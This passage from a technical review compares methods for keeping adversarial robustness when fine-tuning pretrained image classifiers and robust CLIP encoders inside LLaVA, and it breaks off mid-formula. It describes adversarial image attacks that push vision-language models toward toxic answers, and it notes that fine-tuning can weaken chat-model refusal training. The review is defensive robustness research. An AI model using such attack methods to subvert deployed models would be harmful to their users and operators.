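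Adversarial linear probing was the most robust of the six methods on Caltech256 but by far the least robust on CIFAR-10. The clean accuracy of ordinary linear probing helps predict which will happen. With Swin, its clean accuracy was 3 points below ordinary full fine-tuning on Caltech256 and 8 points below on CIFAR-10, where the frozen features evidently suit the task less well. Across 51 models and five datasets, the relative gap in clean accuracy between the two methods correlated at 0.90 with the relative gap in robust accuracy after adversarial training. The data points are not independent, because the calculation pairs every fully fine-tuned model with every linear probe on the same dataset. Still, a user could run both methods on clean images, which takes little compute, before deciding whether to unfreeze the backbone.

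### Attacks larger than those in pretraining

Inherited robustness also depends on the size of the attack. On dog breeds, adversarial linear probing ranked first at 4/255 but fifth at 8/255. Pretraining had exposed its backbone only to attacks of size 4/255, and training the head at 8/255 couldn't change how far an attack moves the features.

Suppose an attack of 4/255 can move an image's features by up to 1.0 and the nearest decision boundary is 1.5 away, so the attack cannot change the prediction. If the movement grows in proportion to the attack, an attack of 8/255 can move the features by up to 2.0, which is enough to cross the boundary. The movement may grow faster than that, because pretraining did not penalise it beyond 4/255. A new head can shift the boundaries, but only a method that changes the features can reduce how far an attack moves them.

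This probably explains only part of the drop, because a larger attack is harder for every model, including those with features adjusted to attacks of 8/255. Under the larger attack, linear probing kept 42% of its robust accuracy from the smaller one, and the other methods kept only 47% to 53%.

### Training the head first

Hua and colleagues combine the strengths of linear probing and full fine-tuning in a method called robust linear initialization (RoLI).

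1. Freeze the robust backbone and train a new head on attacked images.
2. Keep this head, unfreeze the backbone, and continue training everything on attacked images.

The second stage can also use LoRA, adapters or bias tuning. LoRA and adapter modules start at zero, so they initially leave the probed model unchanged. This is similar to the reason for training the head first on clean images, which is done because an untrained head distorts the backbone's features.

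The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, all with the robust Swin and adversarial training.

| New task | Linear probing: clean / robust | Full fine-tuning, random head: clean / robust | Full fine-tuning, RoLI: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.16% / 37.30% | 93.02% / 59.12% | 94.18% / 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.65% / 25.46% | 74.36% / 35.62% | 76.25% / 37.38% |
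| Caltech256 | 81.79% / 54.47% | 77.35% / 49.13% | 83.78% / 55.42% |
| 200 bird species | 69.88% / 24.56% | 70.83% / 31.55% | 74.28% / 32.03% |
| 120 dog breeds | 91.55% / 45.45% | 65.85% / 24.79% | 91.55% / 45.57% |
| Average | 79.01% / 37.45% | 76.28% / 40.04% | 84.01% / 46.25% |

RoLI improved both figures on all five datasets, but two thirds of the average gain comes from the dog dataset. On that dataset, the final model is almost identical to the linear probe it started from. Under AutoAttack, both had a robust accuracy of 73.5% at 4/255 and 30.9% at 8/255. The second stage added practically nothing, and RoLI did better because it avoided the damage done by full fine-tuning from a random head.

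Stanford Dogs is also an unusually easy case for a frozen backbone. Its photographs come from ImageNet, so the backbone was probably pretrained on many of them, with the same breed labels. Without this dataset, the average gain is 3.2 points in clean accuracy and 2.6 points in robust accuracy.

The gains were smaller for the parameter-efficient methods. Averaged over these and full fine-tuning, RoLI added 3.88 points of clean accuracy and 2.44 points of robust accuracy. (The caption of the paper's main results table swaps these two numbers.) On the bird dataset, where linear probing was not very robust, RoLI raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points for adapters, 2.9 for LoRA and 4.2 for bias tuning.

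RoLI also takes nearly twice as long as adversarial full fine-tuning alone. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* reports that 40 epochs on Caltech256 with a Swin took 13.5 hours for adversarial full fine-tuning and 12.0 hours for adversarial linear probing. Freezing the backbone saves little time because generating the attacks takes most of it. Linear probing on clean images took 0.7 hours.

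Training the first head on clean images is therefore an attractive compromise. Hua and colleagues did this on Caltech256, then adversarially fine-tuned the full model, and reached 83.23% clean accuracy and 52.85% robust accuracy. This method achieved about nine tenths of RoLI's gain in clean accuracy and six tenths of its gain in robust accuracy, and took roughly 5% more training time than starting from a random head.

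### Keeping the pretraining statistics

Two earlier methods also start from a robust backbone and fine-tune all its weights on attacked images, but they change the training instead of the starting head. One of them, *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), preserves information from pretraining through the batch normalisation layers.

They train two networks that share all their weights except those in the normalisation layers. The "frozen" network keeps the means and standard deviations from pretraining, while the "adaptive" one calculates them from the new images. In each training step, the attack targets the adaptive network. Half of the attacked images then go through each network, and the shared weights are updated to reduce

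$$L_{\text{adaptive}} + \lambda L_{\text{frozen}}.$$

Suppose a unit's values had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in pretraining, but a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on the new images. A value of 6 is normalized to 4 in the frozen network and 0.5 in the adaptive one. The shared weights have to work in both networks, which limits how far they can move from weights that suited the pretraining statistics. After training, the user keeps only the adaptive network, so predictions take no longer than usual.

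The frozen network also changes the gradients. With ordinary batch normalisation, doubling all the weights that feed a unit doesn't change its normalised output, but it halves the gradient. Training usually includes a penalty that shrinks the weights, which makes the gradients larger and noisier. Fixing the statistics prevents this. Liu and colleagues measured larger but steadier gradients with their method, and a smaller version of the drop in robust accuracy that often occurs late in adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell by 0.5 points from the best epoch to the last, instead of 2.9.

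Across five datasets, the method averaged 2.2 points more clean accuracy and 1.2 points more robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, though robust accuracy fell slightly on two datasets. Some of the benefit probably comes from the gradients rather than from preserved information. When Liu and colleagues replaced the pretraining statistics with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the results got worse but still beat ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on some datasets.

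The same paper tests the feature penalty that Shafahi and colleagues used on clean images, but applies it to attacked images during adversarial fine-tuning. On Caltech256 it raised clean accuracy slightly and lowered robust accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it improved neither. Holding the features close to their old values may do more harm than good when training on attacked images already pushes the network toward robustness.

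### Separating clean and attacked images

*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) starts from a conflict between the two terms of TRADES, a loss used in many versions of adversarial fine-tuning. One term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the other penalises any difference between the class probabilities for the clean and attacked versions of an image.

Xu and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of the clean and attack terms with respect to the backbone's weights, and found that the gradients pointed in largely different directions and sometimes conflicted. For example, if the clean term gives a step of (1, 2) and the attack term gives a step of (1, −2), the sum is (2, 0), so the largest part of each step is canceled.

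Their remedy is to add a LoRA correction to the backbone and use it only for clean images. Write h for the network with its backbone alone and h′ for the network with the correction added. For a clean image x, its attacked version x̃ and the right class y, the loss is

$$\lambda_1 L(h'(x), y) + (1-\lambda_1)\,L(h(\tilde{x}), y) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(\tilde{x}),\, h'(x)\big).$$

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities. The clean term updates the correction and the head but not the backbone, which is trained only on attacked images. Clean images still affect the backbone indirectly, because the last term brings its predictions on attacked images closer to the corrected network's predictions on clean ones. The user discards the correction after training.

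The method automatically sets the weights λ₁ to 1 − a and λ₂ to 6a, where a is the corrected network's accuracy on clean training images. At an accuracy of 30%, the weights are 0.7 and 1.8, so learning the task gets substantial weight. At 90%, they are 0.1 and 5.4, and training concentrates on attacked images. The learning rate also halves automatically when robust accuracy on held-out images stops improving, so the user doesn't have to search for good settings.

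On six datasets with a ResNet-50, AutoLoRa averaged 1.2 points higher robust accuracy than TWINS under AutoAttack, with gains ranging from 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 to 3.0 on dog breeds. With a smaller ResNet-18, robust accuracy was also higher on all six, but clean accuracy was lower on all six, by up to 1.1 points. The experiments don't establish that separating the gradients caused the improvement, because AutoLoRa also trains the backbone to match the corrected network's class probabilities, and Xu and colleagues did not test the two effects separately.

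Hua and colleagues report that RoLI outperforms TWINS and AutoLoRa, but they compare RoLI on a Swin with published results for the other two on a ResNet-50, which has less than a third as many weights. Over the five datasets, TWINS averaged 74.38% clean and 36.41% robust accuracy, and AutoLoRa averaged 69.62% and 39.32%. Adversarial full fine-tuning of the Swin from a random head, with none of these methods, already did better, averaging 76.28% and 40.04%. The comparison with TWINS and AutoLoRa is therefore little evidence of which method is best, though the comparison with a random head on the same Swin is sound evidence for RoLI.

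### Robust and ordinary starts

All three methods assume a robust backbone. To test how much the backbone's robustness matters, Liu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from three starting points. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Starting weights | Caltech256: clean / robust | Birds: clean / robust | Dogs: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
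| Random | 49.0% / 31.8% | 12.4% / 3.7% | 7.3% / 3.6% |
| Ordinary pretraining | 64.7% / 39.9% | 53.3% / 19.7% | 42.0% / 13.3% |
| Robust pretraining | 75.9% / 48.4% | 65.7% / 26.6% | 60.1% / 19.8% |

Ordinary pretraining was much better than no pretraining. Robust pretraining added a further 6 to 9 points of robust accuracy and 11 to 18 points of clean accuracy.

The gap can be much wider for parameter-efficient methods. None of the methods that Hua and colleagues tested on Caltech256 reached 20% robust accuracy when starting from an ordinary ViT or Swin, but all exceeded 45% when starting from a robust one. Linear probing did worst from an ordinary start, at 0.6% or less, because it keeps the backbone frozen and so cannot make its features more robust.

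Whether the pretrained model is robust matters less on an easy task with plenty of data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial full fine-tuning gave the ordinary ViT a robust accuracy of 50.5% and the robust ViT 51.6%. Even LoRA, which changes few weights, reached 47.7% when it started from the ordinary ViT.

A larger pretraining dataset did not make up for the lack of robust pretraining. Hua and colleagues tested CLIP's image encoder, a ViT pretrained on two billion captioned images. After adversarial full fine-tuning on Caltech256, its robust accuracy was only 5.3%, compared with 25.9% for the ordinary ImageNet ViT and 36.7% for the robust one.

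Some of these results look like failed training rather than a lack of robustness, because the models did poorly even on clean images. The ordinary Swin with LoRA ended with a clean accuracy of 0.29% on Caltech256, about what random guessing among its 257 classes would give. After full fine-tuning, the CLIP encoder's clean accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 71.0% for the robust ViT.

Xu and colleagues found something similar when they varied the attack size in pretraining and kept it at 8/255 in fine-tuning. With the TRADES loss and a dataset of textures, a ResNet-18 with ordinary pretraining reached 23.9% clean and 7.2% robust accuracy. Adversarial pretraining at 1/255 raised these to 47.1% and 23.6%, and pretraining at 8/255 gave 47.4% and 25.5%. Pretraining at 1/255 can't have supplied much robustness at 8/255, so it may have helped mainly by giving the network features it could use to learn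 the new task under attack.

### Raising the attack size gradually

Ngnawé and colleagues investigated why adversarial fine-tuning from ordinary backbones so often fails. They fully fine-tuned networks for 50 epochs against attacks of various sizes and compared their clean accuracy with that of networks given standard fine-tuning. Training against attacks of size 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%, and at 4/255 every combination of backbone and dataset lost at least 10%. In the worst cases, clean accuracy ended below 5%.

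Adversarial fine-tuning delayed learning. With standard fine-tuning, accuracy rose from the first epoch, but with attacks of 4/255 it didn't pass 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, epoch 25 on car models and after epoch 30 on aircraft types. The longer the delay, the worse the final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9.

A likely reason is that an ordinary backbone's features are useful for the new task but easy to attack. Large attacks from the first step make these features useless before the head has learned anything from them, and training damages them in its attempt to resist the attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore let the network learn the task first. If the final attack size is ε, they use α(t)ε in epoch t, where

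$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] 1 & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, training uses clean images for about the first quarter of the 50 epochs. The attack size then grows by 0.16/255 per epoch until it reaches its final value of 4/255 at epoch 37. The increase has to be gradual because switching directly from clean images to full-size attacks made accuracy collapse, and it didn't recover unless the switch came very early.

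The table gives results for aircraft types at 4/255, with robust accuracy measured by ten steps of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD. The last column uses robust backbones and attacks of a fixed size.

| Architecture | Ordinary start, fixed size: clean / robust | Ordinary start, gradual: clean / robust | Robust start, fixed size: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 6.4% / 2.8% | 58.6% / 13.2% | 63.0% / 43.3% |
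| Swin | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% | 74.0% / 56.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.6% / 4.5% | 78.4% / 38.0% | 78.3% / 62.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.4% / 2.9% | 53.1% / 11.1% | 63.1% / 41.8% |

The gradual schedule turned complete failures into usable classifiers. It brought Swin and ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) level with the robust backbones in clean accuracy, but all four ordinary backbones remained 24 to 31 points behind in robust accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy was smaller on Caltech256, at about 6 points for ConvNeXt and 16 for ViT. Starting from a robust backbone therefore does more than prevent failed training, at least on difficult tasks.

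Across six ordinary backbones and five datasets, the schedule always raised clean accuracy and expected robustness, which is the average accuracy over all attack sizes up to the target. But when robust accuracy was measured at the full attack size, a fixed size did better in 9 of the 30 combinations at 4/255 and in 2 of 30 at 8/255. With robust backbones, the schedule usually raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, so users who already have a robust backbone may prefer a fixed size.

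The schedule also changes how CLIP compares with an ordinary ViT. With attacks fixed at 8/255, a CLIP ViT had a robust accuracy of 7.3% on Caltech256, compared with 19.5% for an ordinary ViT. With the schedule, the CLIP ViT reached 33.7% and the ordinary ViT 26.9%, and the CLIP ViT was also more robust on the other four datasets. Hua and colleagues' poor result with CLIP may therefore be due more to how they fine-tuned it than to the quality of its features.

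It is less certain that the delay itself causes the low accuracy. Both could result from the damage to the features early in training, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether there are other causes.

### A comparison of 40 backbones

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests the value of robust pretraining on a much larger scale. It covers 40 backbones with 5 million to 90 million weights, six small datasets, and two losses (TRADES and ordinary adversarial training). Each combination was trained in three separate ways, with adversarial linear probing for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, which makes 1,440 configurations. All training attacks had size 4/255.

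Robust backbones took the first three places both in linear probing and after 5 epochs of full fine-tuning, but the best of them came ninth after 50 epochs. The winner at 50 epochs was a ConvNeXt with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, fine-tuned with TRADES. Its total score was 61% higher than the best score after 5 epochs and 53% higher than the best for linear probing.

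This doesn't necessarily contradict the smaller studies, where starting from a robust model helped, because the ranking measures something broader. It combines results on clean images, on common corruptions such as blur, and under AutoAttack in three norms. Only a fifth of it concerns the kind of attack used in training, so a backbone can rank highly without being the most robust to that attack.

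The two kinds of backbone also differed in their pretraining data. Only five of the 40 were robust, and all five were pretrained only on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The benchmark is good evidence that a strong ordinary backbone can compete when fine-tuning is long, but it can't show whether robust pretraining on the larger dataset would have worked even better.

The benchmark also reports that robust backbones do better when fine-tuning uses a different loss from pretraining. This was the case for the best robust backbone on five of the six datasets. But the robust backbones' pretraining was based on ordinary adversarial training, so changing the loss meant fine-tuning with TRADES. TRADES was the better loss overall, which could explain the result even if the change itself didn't help.

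Linear probing was the better of the two low-compute methods for predicting which configurations would do well after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. However, robust backbones have a much larger advantage under linear probing than after long fine-tuning, so it can mislead someone choosing between a robust and an ordinary backbone.

### Cheaper attacks

Generating attacks takes most of the time in adversarial fine-tuning, so the obvious way to speed it up is to use fewer attack steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε instead of seven or ten smaller ones. Training from scratch with FGSM often leads to catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse in robustness that Pan studied.

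*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* finds that the collapse is much less of a problem when fine-tuning starts from a robust backbone. With a robust Swin, FGSM's average robust accuracy was 0.39 points lower than seven-step PGD's at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, but training took about a quarter of the time. Its clean accuracy was 0.35 and 1.21 points higher, respectively. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning at 8/255 took under four hours with FGSM and 13.5 hours with PGD.

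On Caltech256, full fine-tuning with FGSM was stable at a perturbation size of 8/255 but began to overfit at 12/255. Adapters remained stable up to 12/255, bias tuning up to 16/255, and linear probing up to 32/255, the largest size tested. The paper suggests that training fewer weights prevents this overfitting by limiting how much the features can change. Two techniques that prevent it when training from scratch brought no improvement in fine-tuning, and one increased training time by 51%.

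In the same paper, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM at 8/255 fell almost to zero under PGD. The ResNet-50 differs from the Swin in architecture as well as starting weights, so the comparison doesn't prove that the Swin's stability comes from robust pretraining. The robust accuracies also come from each run's best epoch under ten-step PGD. It is therefore safer, when using FGSM, to check the model with a stronger attack during training and keep an earlier version in case it collapses.

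## Do the findings hold for vision-language and language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, but many people now adapt larger models that also handle language. LLaVA, for example, answers questions about pictures, so anyone who can alter the picture can attack the model. It consists of CLIP's image encoder, a language model with about seven billion weights, and a small projection that turns the encoder's features into inputs for the language model.

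An image encoder's robustness can carry over to a vision-language model built on it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, trained LLaVA on unaltered images with an adversarially pretrained encoder. Under a strong attack of size 8/255, this model answered 25.9% of questions correctly, compared with 0% for a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder. How much robustness carries over depends on how the encoder was made robust and whether it stays frozen.

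### Making CLIP's encoder robust after pretraining

CLIP has an image encoder g and a text encoder, which produce lists of features of the same length. To classify a picture, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class. CLIP then chooses the class whose text features t_k point in the direction closest to the image's features, as measured by cosine similarity:

$$f_k(x) = \cos\big(g(x),\, t_k\big)$$

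The text features serve as a linear head, so a user can switch to new classes without training. This is called zero-shot classification, and it resembles linear probing because the backbone stays the same.

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, made the encoder robust with a method called TeCoA. It is adversarial training with the text features as the head:

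$$\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x+\delta)}}\right]$$

They report an average gain of more than 31 points in robust accuracy over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. However, the attacks were weak. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original version trained with two-step PGD at 1/255, and later researchers got better results with ten steps.

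*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) points out two weaknesses of TeCoA. Its loss involves only the class names in the training data, usually the 1,000 from ImageNet, so the features may become less useful for anything else. The loss also compares features by cosine similarity, which ignores their scale. Training could double every feature without affecting the loss, but LLaVA's projection would then receive features twice as large as those it was trained on.

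Their alternative, FARE, needs no labels or text. It keeps the features of the altered image close to those that the original encoder, g₀, gives the unaltered one:

$$\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|g(x+\delta) - g_0(x)\|_2^2\right]$$

This fills the gap in Shafahi and colleagues' feature penalty, which compares features only on unaltered images. Suppose the new features stay within 0.5 of the unaltered image's original features under every allowed change. Leaving the image unaltered counts as an allowed change, so its new features are also within 0.5 of its original ones. By the triangle inequality, an attack can then move the new features by at most 1.0. In practice this limit is an estimate, because PGD may miss the worst change.

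FARE also protects classes that are missing from the training data. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that if the features move by a distance d, their cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 2d divided by the features' original length. If the length is 10 and the features move by 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1.

### Replacing the encoder in a finished model

Because FARE roughly preserves the original features, a user can put the new encoder into an already trained LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this with encoders trained at 4/255. The table gives scores on unaltered images and then under attack at 4/255. Caption scores use CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions and can exceed 100.

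| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions: clean / attacked | VQAv2 questions: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 / 35.3 | 63.2% / 31.7% |
| FARE | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3% / 30.5% |

FARE preserved much more of the clean performance than TeCoA and gave about as much robustness. The attack still removed more than half of FARE's score on both tasks. The training took two passes over ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

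Several newer methods combine the two ideas. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws on both TeCoA and FARE and reports better results than either. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the original text encoder to decide how far each image's features may move. Replacing LLaVA's encoder is still a common test, used for instance in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026).

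### Training a language model around a robust encoder

Replacing the encoder involves no training on a new task, so it can't show whether robustness survives such training. Building the whole model around a robust encoder is a better test. Standard LLaVA training has two stages, both on unaltered images. The first trains the projection on images with captions, and the second trains the projection and the language model to follow instructions about images. The encoder stays frozen throughout, so this is like linear probing with a much larger head.

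Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA in this way with several encoders. The table gives average scores for two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, under attacks of size 8/255. The last encoder has the same size and design as CLIP's, but its developers trained it adversarially from the start on a huge set of images and captions from the web.

| Frozen encoder | Captions: clean / attacked | Questions: clean / attacked |
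|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.5% / 0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5% / 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 / 7.3 | 36.6% / 10.1% |
| Adversarially pretrained on web images and captions | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9% / 25.9% |

The last model's robustness must come from its encoder, the only part trained on attacked images. Robust pretraining on ImageNet alone helped much less. Malik and colleagues infer that an encoder has to learn from images and text together, but the ImageNet encoder was also smaller and trained on far less data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of text.

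Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, measured robustness before and after LLaVA training. They adversarially pretrained a CLIP model on web data, using more than five billion training samples. In zero-shot ImageNet classification, its accuracy was 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack at 4/255, so it kept about 80% of its accuracy. After they trained LLaVA around the frozen encoder, accuracy on VQAv2 was 74.8% on clean images and 59.6% under attack, again about 80%. Under attack, the LLaVA model kept 83% and 78% of its clean score on two captioning datasets and 70% on questions about text in images.

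These shares come from different tasks, and Wang and colleagues attacked only a sample of the images. Still, the shares show no sign that training billions of other weights on unaltered images destroyed the encoder's robustness. This agrees with Shafahi and colleagues' much smaller experiments on frozen backbones.

Measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack here too. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reports a COCO caption score of 61.1 for a LLaVA with a FARE encoder under a single attack at 4/255. The score fell to 35.1 under a stronger procedure, which tries several correct captions as targets and repeats the attack on images where it has not succeeded. The figures in the table above come from this stronger kind of procedure.

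### What a frozen encoder can't pass on

As with image classifiers, robustness depends heavily on the new images. Wang and colleagues' CLIP model had 91.7% clean accuracy on car models and 88.0% under attack at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, which has tiny images, the figures were 95.1% and 68.0%. On satellite photographs they were 37.8% and 5.0%, so the attack left less than a seventh of an already low accuracy. Pretraining on web images doesn't make an encoder robust on every kind of image, even though it covers many more subjects than ImageNet does.

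Adversarial fine-tuning on a narrow task can also lower an encoder's clean performance and robustness on other tasks. Malik and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of ViT-H, a large encoder, in LLaVA. One had only adversarial pretraining on web images and captions, and the other was also adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. The first scored 122.7 on clean COCO images and 57.2 under attack at 8/255, while the second scored 106.3 and 43.9.

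A developer can test a robust encoder more quickly than by training a whole LLaVA with it. Malik and colleagues train a linear map from the encoder's features to CLIP's features, then measure zero-shot accuracy under attack. The encoders that did well on this test also gave more robust LLaVA models. The test has a similar purpose to measuring feature sensitivity before linear probing, but it also checks whether the features suit a model that works with text.

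Adding an ordinary encoder to a model with a robust one can remove most of the model's robustness. In *Robust-LLaVA*, a model with one robust encoder scored 110.4 on clean COCO images and 93.2 under a single attack at 4/255. Adding the ordinary CLIP encoder and training the model in the usual way raised the clean score to 125.9 but lowered the score under attack to 18.1. CLIP alone scored 12.4 under the same attack.

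A likely reason is that the language model learned to rely on CLIP's more informative but fragile features. In the example based on Tsipras and colleagues' work, clean training likewise put weight on weak features that an attacker could easily change. The robust encoder's weights never changed, so freezing a robust component doesn't protect a system that can also use a fragile one.

### Unfreezing the encoder

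Full fine-tuning on unaltered images was the most damaging method for many robust classifiers. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that does this to a robust encoder inside a multimodal language model. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) finds that robust CLIP encoders remain robust when used to judge how similar two images look, including after fine-tuning on human judgements. That is encouraging, but judging similarity is a much narrower task than answering questions.

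Two groups have unfrozen the encoder while training on attacked images. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked images during its second stage. With the encoder frozen, this raised the average caption score under attack at 8/255 from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and question-answering accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. When they also updated the encoder, the caption score under attack was only 35.1, lower than the 41.6 without adversarial training in LLaVA.

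Wang and colleagues also updated the encoder during adversarial instruction tuning, but at one twentieth of the learning rate they used for the rest of the model. The table shows their results for VQAv2 and COCO.

| LLaVA training around the robust CLIP encoder | VQAv2: clean / 4/255 / 8/255 | COCO captions: clean / 4/255 / 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, encoder frozen | 74.8% / 59.6% / 41.1% | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 |
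| Attacks of 4/255, encoder updated | 73.8% / 64.9% / 43.9% | 116.6 / 104.4 / 79.8 |
| Attacks of 8/255, encoder updated | 69.5% / 61.0% / 52.4% | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 |

Training with attacks of 4/255 improved every score under attack but slightly lowered performance on clean inputs. Training with attacks of 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy under attacks of that size by 11 points, but it lowered the caption score under attacks of 4/255.

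The two sets of results may be compatible. Wang and colleagues don't report adversarial tuning with a frozen encoder, which might have worked even better. The low learning rate may also have limited the damage, as it did when Yamada and Otani fine-tuned corruption-robust networks. Until someone varies the learning rate while keeping everything else fixed, freezing a robust encoder is the safer choice. Both groups found that adversarial instruction tuning failed when it started from an ordinary CLIP encoder.

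### Word changes have no natural ε

The pictures that an image attack is allowed to produce form a norm ball, such as all those within 8/255 of the original. Almost all of them look the same to a person, and an attacker can move between them in small steps.

Text has no intermediate steps between one word and the next, and the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Replacing "film" with "movie" in a review doesn't change its verdict, but replacing "good" with "bad" reverses it. For this reason, *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which adversarially fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder, excludes attacks that replace whole tokens, the units of text that the encoder reads.

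Researchers can instead define the allowed changes by a rule, such as a list of synonyms for each word. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted substitutes, the sentence has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible versions. Robust accuracy is then well defined, but only for that list. A longer list makes the test harder, and a poorly chosen one may include substitutes that should change the answer.

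### Chains of fine-tuned text classifiers

In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) studied ten pairs of classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. In each pair, someone had fine-tuned one classifier to make the other. The researchers attacked all the models with six methods, which included changing characters, substituting synonyms and rephrasing sentences, on 100 examples from each of four English datasets of film and product reviews.

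In eight pairs, all from the BERT family of language models, the attacks succeeded more often after fine-tuning, by an average of 16.84 percentage points. In the other two pairs, which used a related design called ELECTRA, the attacks succeeded less often. The paper also reports an average rise of 12.60 points, apparently across all ten pairs, although there is one passage where it is given as the figure for BERT alone.

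These results are weak evidence that fine-tuning removes robustness. Qin and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of altered texts that a model classifies wrongly. If a model misclassifies 40% of the original reviews, the attack success rate could be about 40% even if no alteration changed its answers. Fine-tuning for another task could therefore raise the rate just by making the model worse at classifying English reviews.

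The two largest rises, of more than 30 and 35 points, fit this concern. Judging by the models' names, one pair goes from detecting hate speech in tweets to detecting harassment in Spanish tweets, and the other goes from classifying the sentiment of financial texts to classifying environmental, social and governance topics. A fairer test would attack each model on its own task and count only texts that it classified correctly before the attack.

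The study also doesn't indicate that the original classifiers were trained to be robust. It therefore measures how the vulnerability of ordinary models changes, as Zhang and colleagues did with ordinary ImageNet backbones, and can't show what happens to deliberately trained robustness. Two ELECTRA pairs are too few to establish that the design itself protects a model.

When an attack fooled the original model, it also fooled the fine-tuned one 78.57% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 71.3%.) Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because attacks succeeded 52.70% of the time on average across the models. The rest suggests that fine-tuned text classifiers inherit some weaknesses, as image classifiers do.

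### Safety training in chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data are harmless. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found instruction tuning can harm the safety training of language models, but they don't measure the effect themselves. The likely cause is that the new loss doesn't protect the behaviour that earlier training produced, and classifiers can lose robustness for a similar reason. The measurements aren't comparable, because people can phrase a harmful request in countless ways, with no agreed distance between phrasings and no ε, so robust accuracy in the sense used for images isn't defined. A refusal rate describes only the requests in the test, and a certificate for small changes to an image doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests.

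Attacks through images are easier to define, even on chat models. *Robust-LLaVA* paired 1,200 prompts with an image altered to encourage toxic answers. LLaVA gave 503 toxic answers with the ordinary CLIP encoder and 137 with the most robust one. The allowed change to the image was 128/255, far larger than the 4/255 used to train the robust encoder, so that training could not have guaranteed the reduction.

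### Which findings carry over

The benefit of keeping a robust backbone frozen carries over best, since two groups found it with different encoders and a new component thousands of times larger than a linear head. The benefit still depends on the new images.

Adversarially training all the weights helps less reliably. It often made robust classifiers more robust than adversarial linear probing did, but in the only direct comparison inside LLaVA, updating the encoder made the model less robust. That comparison covers one encoder and one training recipe, so the result may not generalize.

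In classifiers, the largest loss of robustness found comes from full fine-tuning on unaltered images. This has not been tested in multimodal language models, although the reasons for expecting the loss also apply to large encoders. For text, the experiment still to be done is to train a classifier to withstand a fixed set of word changes, fine-tune it on ordinary text, and attack it on its new task with the same set of changes.

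## What is a guarantee given before adaptation worth afterwards?

A developer who releases a robust backbone might publish certificates for its test images, a limit on how far attacks can move its features, or only a robust accuracy. Whether the people who adapt the backbone can rely on any of these depends on which networks and images the original statement covered. A proved guarantee usually has the form

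$$\text{for all } \theta \in \Theta,\; x \in X \text{ and } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon:\quad P(\theta, x, \delta).$$

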